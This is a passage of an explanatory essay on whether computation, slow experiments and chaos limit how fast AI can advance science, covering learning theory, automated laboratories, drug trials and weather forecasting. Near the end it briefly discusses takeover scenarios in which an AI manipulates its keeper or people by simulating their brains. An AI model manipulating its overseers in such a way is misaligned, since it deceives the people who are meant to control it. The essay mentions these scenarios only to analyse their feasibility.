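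Schuster and colleagues point out that liquids, solids and magnets are easy to recognise in practice. The hard-to-recognise states in their paper require forces that act on many particles at once, and the number of particles grows in proportion to the correlation range. Most forces in nature involve only a few particles, and it is unknown whether such forces can produce states as hard to recognise. Theoretical arguments suggest that for many phases the computation needed grows only as a power of the correlation length, and that a simple measurement such as magnetisation is enough.

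### From ciphers to the real world

Four premises connect these theorems to the claim that computation will stop AI from learning important things about the world:

1. Some rules are too expensive to find, even with enough examples to determine them.
2. Some important facts about matter, living things or people follow such rules.
3. No rough approximation that is easy to learn would serve nearly as well.
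4. Experiments and prior knowledge do not provide a way round the difficulty.

Some rules very likely take too much computation to find, since this follows from assumptions that cryptographers have tested for decades. Encrypted messages are part of the social world, so at least one kind of social fact is hard to learn. But people made those messages hard to read on purpose. Nobody has shown that the workings of a disease or an economy are as hard to discover, and the phases of matter that people encounter mostly seem easy to recognise.

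Approximations are useless against a good cipher, because a key that is nearly right won't decrypt the message. For other problems they often work well. A doctor can choose a drug without predicting what every molecule in the patient's body will do, and a forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time can be valuable.

Experiments can make an even bigger difference. In the parity problem, the learner only receives random inputs. If it could choose them, it could set one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, and the label would show whether that position counts. Repeating each test 15 times and taking the majority answer would deal with the wrong labels, if the errors were independent. After 3,840 tests, the learner would have about a 99 per cent chance of knowing the whole rule, with almost no computing. The computer scientist Dana Angluin found that simple grammars also become efficiently learnable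 if the learner can ask whether a sentence is correct and see counterexamples to its guesses.

Choosing the inputs doesn't always help. Pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers use, follow a secret key but look random even to someone who chooses the inputs. And nobody can control every variable in an economy. Still, the theorems about random examples are a poor guide to subjects in which experiments are easy to run.

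Prior knowledge can help just as much. Someone who knows how the blocks in the magnet example were scrambled has no difficulty, and a scientist who knows part of a mechanism may need only a small search to find the rest.

### Is nature easy to learn?

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) makes a well-known argument that important natural patterns are not like ciphers. There are $2^{2^n}$ possible yes-or-no rules for *n* bits, and even for *n* = 260, writing down a typical one would take more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Yet neural networks with only millions of parameters can recognise a cat in a million-pixel image. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's explanation is that physics produces a tiny and unusually simple subset of all possible patterns.

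They give several reasons. Most interactions are local, meaning that each part of a system directly affects only its neighbours. Many laws are symmetric, for example the same in one place as in another. The equations usually multiply only a few variables together at a time. With 100 variables and at most four multiplied together, there are about 4.6 million possible terms, compared with $2^{100}$ combinations of 100 bits. Nature is also layered, with atoms making up molecules and molecules making up cells, and a deep network can build up its answer in similar stages. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, likewise attributes much of deep learning's success to locality and to complex things being made of simpler parts.

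But a rule can be simple to write down and still be hard to find. Lin and colleagues set out to explain how small networks can represent useful rules, but did not address how quickly networks can learn them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticizes this omission, arguing that the real puzzle is how networks find the functions that work. A parity rule on 256 bits takes only 256 bits to write down. It also has a layered structure, since a computer can combine the chosen bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in at most eight rounds.

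Locality doesn't guarantee that learning is easy either. Bangachev and colleagues studied noisy equations that each involve only *k* of the *n* hidden numbers. The fastest known methods take roughly $n^k$ steps, and the researchers proved that a much faster method would also speed up solving ordinary noisy equations. With a thousand hidden numbers, $n^k$ is a billion for *k* = 3 but $10^{60}$ for *k* = 20. Locality therefore helps a lot when each observation depends on only a few numbers, but much less when it depends on twenty. The result on phases of matter likewise shows that symmetry is not enough to make learning easy. Shamir concluded that explaining why networks learn so well would require assumptions about both the inputs and the rule, because a problem can still be hard when only one of them is well-behaved.

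Deep learning's record is better evidence that much of nature is learnable. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, conjectured that any pattern in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", one that runs on an ordinary computer. His main example was AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A typical protein could take about $10^{300}$ shapes, too many to try one by one, yet proteins fold in milliseconds. Hassabis inferred that something must guide them to the right shape. AlphaFold learned enough about this from some 170,000 known structures to predict many others to within the width of an atom.

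Evolution needs proteins that fold reliably, and small changes to a protein often leave its shape much the same. These are better reasons to think the pattern is learnable than the speed of folding, because encryption is also fast but hard to learn. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis suggests more generally that most things in nature have a stable structure that has survived over time, and that a network could probably learn it. This is plausible for cells and mountains, but less so for a financial market, where traders who notice a pattern may destroy it by using it.

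AlphaFold's success may also be partly due to the choice of problem. Hassabis says DeepMind looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. We can't infer from successes on such problems how common problems without these features are. But the successes do show that a problem can have so many possible solutions that it looks hopeless and still be easy for a learner that finds the right structure. Theory can't yet identify those problems in advance. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that no single classical framework fully explains the success of deep learning.

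Another objection is that computational hardness limits people too. A brain can't try $2^{256}$ rules either, so if finding a rule takes more computation than any computer can do, no scientist is likely to have found it except by luck or with a revealing experiment. Such rules give people no advantage over AI, but they could keep AI from getting far ahead. If each extra bit doubles the work, a machine with a million times as much computing power can handle only about 20 more bits. This limit matters only in subjects where the remaining unknowns are that hard.

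### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

So far the question has been whether a learner can find a rule or not. In January 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to measure how much structure a learner with limited computation can find. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

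$$|P|+\mathbb E\!\left[\log_2\frac1{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to this learner.

Suppose a record contains a million bits. With a 1,000-bit program that predicts it crudely, encoding the record takes another 900,000 bits, for a total of 901,000. With a 50,000-bit program, it takes another 700,000, for a total of 750,000. If no other program within the time limit gives a smaller total, the record has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 700,000 bits.

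A cipher gives a very different result. If a secure generator expands a 256-bit key into a million bits, Solomonoff's ideal learner, which has unlimited computing time, can describe those bits with little more than the key and the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any efficient learner, the same bits have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. More examples from the same generator would hardly help an efficient learner.

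Limited computation can also give a learner more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid live or die according to a few simple rules, and patterns such as "gliders" emerge and move across it. A learner with unlimited time could just apply the rules, but one with less time would do better to learn how the patterns behave, which takes a longer program than the rules do. Biology may be similar. Even if physics determines everything a cell does, a biologist without the time to simulate every atom needs to know about genes and membranes.

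Nobody can search all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate adds up the gap between the current loss and the final loss over the course of training. The longer a network keeps improving before it reaches its final loss, the more structure it has found. In typical data sets, the structure found this way is several orders of magnitude smaller than the part that looks random.

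These estimates depend on the networks and the amount of computing used, so they can't establish that the rest is truly random. If a model of the economy stops improving, the remaining error may be irreducible, or it may follow a rule that takes too much computation to find. If the rule is hidden as well as a good cipher hides its message, no computationally feasible test on the data can distinguish the two cases.

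## Experiments that take time

More computing power can't help a learner that is still waiting for its next result. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used this point to argue against expecting sudden AI-driven progress. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly wrote that if a smarter-than-human AI appeared in February 2045, "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to an essay in which such an AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly objected that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have written. Someone would have to do experiments, and most experiments on living things take days, months or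 years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer could run a simulated cell very fast, but people would still have to check it against real cells.

This is a good argument against instant discoveries, but it gives little indication of how long the delay would be, and Kelly himself expected AI to speed up science. His remark about colliders is also overstated, since Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using measurements that were already decades old. How much time faster thinking could save depends partly on how much of a project is thinking.

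### What faster thinking can save

Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and that AI makes it *s* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made a similar point about running programs on many processors.

If a drug project takes ten years, with six spent on trials in patients and the other four entirely on thinking, *p* is 0.4.

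| Speed-up of thinking | Length of project | Speed-up of project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 6.4 years | 1.56 times |
| 100 times | 6.04 years | 1.66 times |
| Unlimited | 6 years | 1.67 times |

Making thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten saves only about four more months. The example also overstates the benefit of AI, because laboratory work and animal tests take up much of the time before trials. If thinking takes only two of the ten years, even infinitely fast thinking would speed up the project by 1.25 times.

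However, the formula treats the six years of trials as fixed, and it describes only one project. A company with enough money and patients could run a hundred projects at once. The first drug wouldn't arrive any sooner, but a hundred times as many would follow. Better thinking could also prevent failures, which would save time without making any cell grow faster. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If a company tried drugs one at a time and each took six years, it would wait 60 years on average for a success. If half its drugs worked, it would wait 12. The real saving would be smaller, because many drugs fail before the six years are up.

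Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies on savings of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts much of what Kelly said. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world, including the need to do many experiments in sequence. He also lists missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. But he thinks intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing an experiment on animals with one on cells in a dish.

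Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new instruments. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He reasons that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, that many could have come years earlier, and that most don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time.

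Amodei's best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of this system since the 1980s, but Amodei says it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. But researchers at the food company Danisco showed only in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and another group identified an essential part of it in 2011. A cleverer biologist might have thought of those experiments sooner but would still have had to do them. Similarly, some researchers may make several discoveries because they have better laboratories as well as better ideas.

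Amodei calls his figures guesses. He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat and improve them an "irreducible" number of times. That number depends on which experiments need the results of earlier ones.

### Which experiments must wait

Experiments can run in parallel if researchers can design them all in advance. A chemist can try a reaction in a hundred solvents in one afternoon. Drug trials usually run in sequence. The first phase tests safety in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works and helps set the dose, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients. Starting with the third phase would expose thousands of people to a dose that nobody had tested.

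Between these cases, researchers can often save time by doing extra experiments. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest concentration at which a substance forms crystals, out of a million possible concentrations. If she tests the middle of the remaining range each time, every test rules out half of it, so she can find the answer in 20 tests, one after another. If she runs 99 tests at once, she can divide the range into 100 parts and keep only one, so she needs just three rounds.

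| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

If each round takes a week, going from 20 rounds to three saves four months and requires 277 extra tests. Going from two rounds to one saves only a week and requires almost a million more. Cheap robots therefore make the first time savings easy, but some waiting usually remains.

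Good planning sometimes removes the need to run experiments one after another. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of *N* variables in a cell directly affect which others. If she can randomise only one variable per experiment, she may need *N* − 1 experiments. In 2005 Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that if she can randomise any number of variables at once, about $\log_2 N+1$ experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. For 1,000 variables, with the logarithm rounded down, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

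The method resembles the one used to find the food behind the man's headaches. The biologist gives each variable a different pattern of ten yeses and noes, choosing from the $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ patterns that contain at least one no. Each position in the pattern corresponds to one experiment, in which she randomises the variables with a yes in that position. For any two variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other, which shows whether the randomised one directly affects the other. To test the opposite direction, she uses an experiment that randomises only the other variable. If no experiment does that, there must be one that randomises neither, and it shows whether the two have any direct connection. She can plan all ten experiments in advance and run them together.

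The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The biologist must have measured every common cause of her variables. There can't be any feedback, in which a variable affects itself through others, and the way she picks her samples must not distort the results. Effects must not cancel out exactly, and each experiment must provide enough data to settle every statistical relationship. But living cells are full of feedback, and nobody can randomise a patient's age. The theorem is also about the number of experiments, not their size or length, so a single experiment might need a million cells or last for decades. Still, it shows that a thousand unknowns don't by themselves require a thousand rounds of experiments.

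### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots that choose and carry out their own experiments are older than modern language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes Adam, a "robot scientist" that by 2009 had proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. In 2015 its successor, Eve, identified an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria. Recent self-driving laboratories use language models for much of the planning, and their records show which steps take the most time.

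OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open bacteria. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. There were six rounds in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, while *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Alexus Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports 29,527 on 480. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

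Staff helped GPT-5 a great deal. In the first round, repeats of the same recipe on some plates varied by more than 40 per cent, so staff changed several of the chemical solutions until the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and after the third round they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. GPT-5 then got access to the internet and to the paper describing the previous record. The next results were much better, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. GPT-5 deserves some credit, because it had suggested several of that paper's important ingredients before seeing it. OpenAI cautions that the project tested only one protein.

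Each reaction took about 20 hours. If the robots had run each round as a single batch, six rounds would have needed five days of incubation, or about 3 per cent of the six months. The biology was therefore not the main cause of delay. Preparing materials, running plates in turn and fixing problems presumably took much longer.

A project by OpenAI and the Polish startup Molecule.one shows a similar pattern. It paired GPT-5.4 with Maria, Molecule.one's AI system and robotic laboratory, to improve a reaction used to make medicines. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that the laboratory was already running 12,000 reactions a week in October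 2025. At that rate, the robots would need only about six days. Yet the project took three months from the first idea to a finished paper, according to Jastrzebski's *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. People wrote the prompts, corrected the procedures, repeated some reactions by hand and wrote up the results.

Google and Molecule.one moved faster in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. They asked Gemini 4 Argon and Maria to find a useful new reaction with little guidance. The project began on 2 October, and within three days the system had proposed removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks of medicines would join, with every step in a single container. On 12 October Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted. The robots started two days later, and the analysis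 was ready six days after that.

The nitrogen atom stayed where it was. Chemists examined the products and found that two starting materials, present in almost all of the experiments, reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had foreseen. By luck, one experiment without that combination worked, as UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports. The system replaced the problem ingredient and succeeded in 37 of its next 96 attempts, then in six of seven final attempts. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says the work took 31 days from idea to validation. The researchers made 52 compounds in all, and Inc. Russia reports that 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

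Planning the first batch took half an hour, and getting its results took eight days. Planning a hundred times faster would have saved less than 30 minutes, but foreseeing the clash might have saved most of a round. So once AI is already this fast, thinking better matters more than thinking faster. The failure also shows a weakness of parallel work. Nearly all the experiments shared one mistaken assumption, so the chemists learned little more from hundreds of them than they would have from a few.

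AI can also reduce the delays around an experiment. Setting one up on a laboratory robot is "surprisingly slow", according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), which describes an AI system that translates a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot. AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* in November 2026, uses AI agents to plan DNA experiments, write the code and operate more than 20 kinds of equipment. In one test, it stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error in 11,382 machine operations, Wataru Nakamura reported in WirelessWire News. It also ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). This gain probably came from better scheduling,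 not faster chemistry, since AutoDNA keeps track of which machines are free. People still refilled supplies and maintained the machines.

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, another system used earlier results to choose, and sometimes avoid, experiments on yeast. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* explains that the system searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns, combined these with measurements of yeast cells and produced 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers selected some of them for testing, and people still had to carry plates between machines. The system wrongly predicted that the amino acid arginine would protect yeast from lithium. It also predicted that another amino acid, glutamate, would protect yeast from formic acid, and the test didn't support its explanation. But the new measurements pointed to a related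 substance, aminoadipate, which did help, improving growth by about 7 per cent for each extra millimole per litre. Another hypothesis didn't need a new experiment because measurements already in the system's database contradicted it.

Fast results still need checking. The A-Lab team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and how the team had to correct its paper.

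All these laboratories worked on problems that give an answer within hours or days, so their speed is a poor guide to slower subjects. Designing a new organism can take hundreds of cycles, according to R&D World. However well the robots work, a hundred cycles take a little over three months if each lasts a day, and more than eight years if each lasts a month.

### How far simulation can replace experiment

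Researchers could avoid much of this waiting if a computer could predict the result. The best evidence that this can work is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which solved much of the protein-folding problem. In the essay that Kelly criticised, an AI was supposed to solve that problem in a few hours.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had been depositing their measurements since it opened with seven structures in 1971. It also compared each protein with related ones from other species, which biologists had found by sequencing genes. So its success depended on half a century of experiments. Simulations based on the laws of physics had made much slower progress over the same period, even though physicists had known the relevant laws since the 1920s.

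DeepMind has published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure its program learned from. For many of them, a biologist no longer has to spend months or years measuring the shape, so not every new fact needs its own experiment. Kelly's claim that people must test a simulation against reality still holds. Protein researchers had a good test, a regular contest in which programs predicted structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published.

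Few other subjects have such an archive. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year. If a model needed as many approved drugs as AlphaFold needed structures, collecting them would take 3,400 years. This comparison is crude, since each trial yields data on many patients and failed drugs are informative too. But it shows why nobody can simply repeat AlphaFold's method for the effects of drugs on people. A doctor also can't predict from a protein's shape what will happen to a patient if a drug blocks that protein for ten years.

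A small experiment can be a poor model of a larger one. In the GPT-5 project, robots tested recipes in tiny wells, and people then tried the best ones by hand in tubes, where the mixture probably gets more oxygen. The cheapest recipe produced about 3 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.3 in the wells. Another recipe produced more than twice as much as the cheapest one in the wells but slightly less in tubes, so relying on the wells alone could have led to choosing the wrong recipe.

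### Clinical trials

Trials in patients are the hardest part to shorten. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. To detect an average benefit of size $\delta$ when patients' results typically vary by $\sigma$, a trial needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients in each group, by a common rule of thumb. Suppose blood pressure varies between patients by 15 points. A drug that lowers it by 2 points then needs about 900 patients per group, while one that lowers it by 10 points needs only 36. If AI finds drugs that work much better, trials can be smaller and faster.

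Researchers can save time by recruiting more people when the outcome they are studying is common and appears quickly, as in the Covid vaccine trials. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines in nine months and argues that two months might have been enough. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine had more than 43,000 participants. Its final analysis came less than four months after the trial began and included 170 cases of Covid, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo. With half as many participants, the trial would have taken roughly twice as long to collect those cases. But even a larger trial could not reveal within a year a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

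Amodei thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for a very effective drug. If the trials in the ten-year project took one year instead of six and AI did the rest a hundred times faster, the project would take 1.04 years, almost ten times as fast. Most of that gain depends on the shorter trials, because with six years of trials the same AI would make the project only 1.66 times as fast.

So far, AI has had a clearer effect on the work before trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company began testing the drug in people in early 2022, about two and a half years after starting the project, which is quick for the industry. The results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients came in November 2024, nearly three years after testing in people began, and larger trials still had to follow.

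In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trial results for drugs that AI had helped to discover. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first phase, well above the usual rate, but about 40 per cent passed the second, which is normal for the industry. Few drugs had got that far, so the second figure is uncertain. If it holds up, AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at identifying which biological targets will help patients, something researchers learn mainly from experiments on people.

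Researchers can shorten trials by measuring an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the benefit itself. Amodei suggests that reliable markers of ageing would let them test anti-ageing drugs without waiting decades. But they first have to show that a drug that improves the marker also improves health, because it may do harm instead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a sign of danger. In 1989 a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

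## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some forecasts of a chaotic system stay out of reach however long anyone studies it, whereas a clinical trial may take ten years but ends with an answer. Suppose the gap between the two paper boats in the stream doubles every second. If they start a millimetre apart, they are about a metre apart after ten seconds. Starting them a thousand times closer together delays this by only ten more seconds.

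Chaos means that small errors grow exponentially like this. An error that starts at $\delta$ grows to $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after a time *t*, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. If $\Delta$ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast becomes useless after

$$T=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

This time is the predictability horizon. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends it by $(\ln 1000)/\lambda$, or about ten doubling times, however long it was before. For the boats, that is about ten seconds.

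### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) worked through an example for the research group AI Impacts. A pinball bounces between three round discs on a flat board without friction. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are at least *L* = 5 centimetres wide. If a ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, the ball hits the curved edge of a disc at a slightly different place, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles this. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, its path is off by at least

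$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d=5d.$$

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom has then grown to 2.4 centimetres, enough to make the ball miss a disc it should have hit in the centre.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible starting error, partly because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. But the principle allows much more precision for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could have a position defined to roughly $10^{-17}$ metres. This correction makes little difference, because making the starting error ten million times smaller extends the prediction by only ten bounces.

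| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |
| Rough quantum limit for an 80-gram ball | 21.9 |

In a real machine, dust, heat and slightly imperfect discs would spoil the forecast long before quantum mechanics did.

### The argument from ceilings

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, generalize from such examples. They point out that machines may have little room to outperform people at a task, for two opposite reasons. People already do some tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, and other tasks are so hard that even an unlimited intellect would do them badly. The presence of chaos can prove that a task is of the second kind, because thinking harder can't supply the decimal places missing from a measurement. They also argue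 that because planning depends on prediction, intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever chaos matters.

They suspect that this applies to people too. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and in a companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger says such errors typically grow over less than a second. It is unknown whether the brain as a whole amplifies them. If it does, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, and a machine could not work out how to manipulate people by running such copies.

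Heninger expects chaos to make AI's advantage in skill over people smaller than one might think, but not close to zero. On the same page, he considers Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, and he thinks this is unlikely.

### Playing well without a forecast

The inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill is the weak step. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board by catching it on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader objected that this refutes the claim about skill, since nobody has shown that scores have a ceiling. Another cited a remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. The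 calculated figure of 12 had no bearing on how long they can play, and a figure of 120 would have led to the same conclusion.

An agent can also control the chaos. Suppose a machine can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it. Its forecast is useless after four bounces if it only watches, but if it corrects the path after every bounce, the error never exceeds about half a millimetre and the ball can keep bouncing between the discs indefinitely. The same reader cited fusion reactors, where fast and fairly simple control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place. He argued that speed, good prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another.

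Control is limited too, by the time between corrections. If the machine could nudge the ball only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach 6 centimetres and the ball would often be lost. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made a similar point about other agents, that someone who can respond more quickly can undo a clever intervention without being clever. So chaos rules out one kind of plan from stories about AI, in which a machine says one odd sentence to its keeper and sets off a long chain of events that ends exactly as it intended. But a machine that can keep checking and correcting doesn't need such a plan.

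The best plan often needs no forecast. A builder can't know which days next year will be wet, but knows that the house needs a roof. Another reader suggested that people with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans like this rather than impossible predictions.

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, had already addressed the claim that uncertainty about the future puts a low limit on useful intelligence. He accepted that prediction has limits but saw no reason to think that people are near them. The size of the birth canal, the energy the brain uses and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if they restricted it to exactly the level where more intelligence would stop helping.

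Sotala based his positive case on research into human experts. They recognise familiar situations from a few cues, and in unfamiliar ones they imagine how events might unfold. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps when they do this. A computer could follow thousands, explore several lines of thought at once and check each against the results. Sotala also pointed out that predictability depends on the predictor. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Skill can also help when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where a good player doesn't know the next card but wins more often over a thousand hands.

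His argument makes it plausible that AI could far exceed human experts, but it doesn't measure the gap in any particular field. Some of his evidence is indirect, such as a long study of Americans from the most able 1 per cent, in which 32 per cent of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20 per cent of the bottom quarter. That suggests extra ability keeps helping within the human range, at least in careers, which depend on much besides prediction. The early version of the paper also concluded that AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks. That conclusion relied on the AI learning mainly from existing records and from subjects like mathematics, where it would not have to wait for experiments. The abstract of the revised version no longer mentions days or weeks.

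### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the best test of these arguments, because forecasters have measured their errors every day for decades. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the traditional two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled in about five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. By the horizon formula, each halving of the starting error would extend the limit by about five days, so the limit would not be permanent.

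In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a permanent one. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm, and they spread to the larger scales. The growth rate $\lambda$ then rises as the error shrinks. Suppose the last doubling before a forecast fails takes five days, the one before it takes half as long, and so on. However small the starting error, the total time is at most

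$$5+2.5+1.25+\dots=10\ \text{days}.$$

Physicists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, where better instruments always gain some time.

Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. More complete simulations put the limit slightly higher. One study found that reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies, the errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill up to about 23 days. If these figures are right, AI can't improve much on the best daily forecasts, which are useful for about ten days.

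However, neural networks have learned to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records, and on many common measures they now beat the best physics-based models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, recall an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. The estimate may have been right for the method it assumed, which was to find a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next, but it was not a limit on learning in general. Neural networks learn a smooth rule for how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, and they can apply what happened in one region to another.

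### Forecasts made with hindsight

In a study they first released in 2025, Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, and it forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input. They took the starting states from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Because ERA5 contains errors, they looked for slightly different starting states that would give better forecasts.

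They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and changed the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer and longer periods. They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, using up to 14 days of later weather. For 61 of those starting times, they also used 32 days.

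At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less squared error on average, and each of the 732 improved by at least 77 per cent. In the longer runs, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and were still better than chance at 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the typical errors in such data. Vonich and Hakim concluded that a model can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from some starting states, which should be impossible if small errors erase all the information within two weeks.

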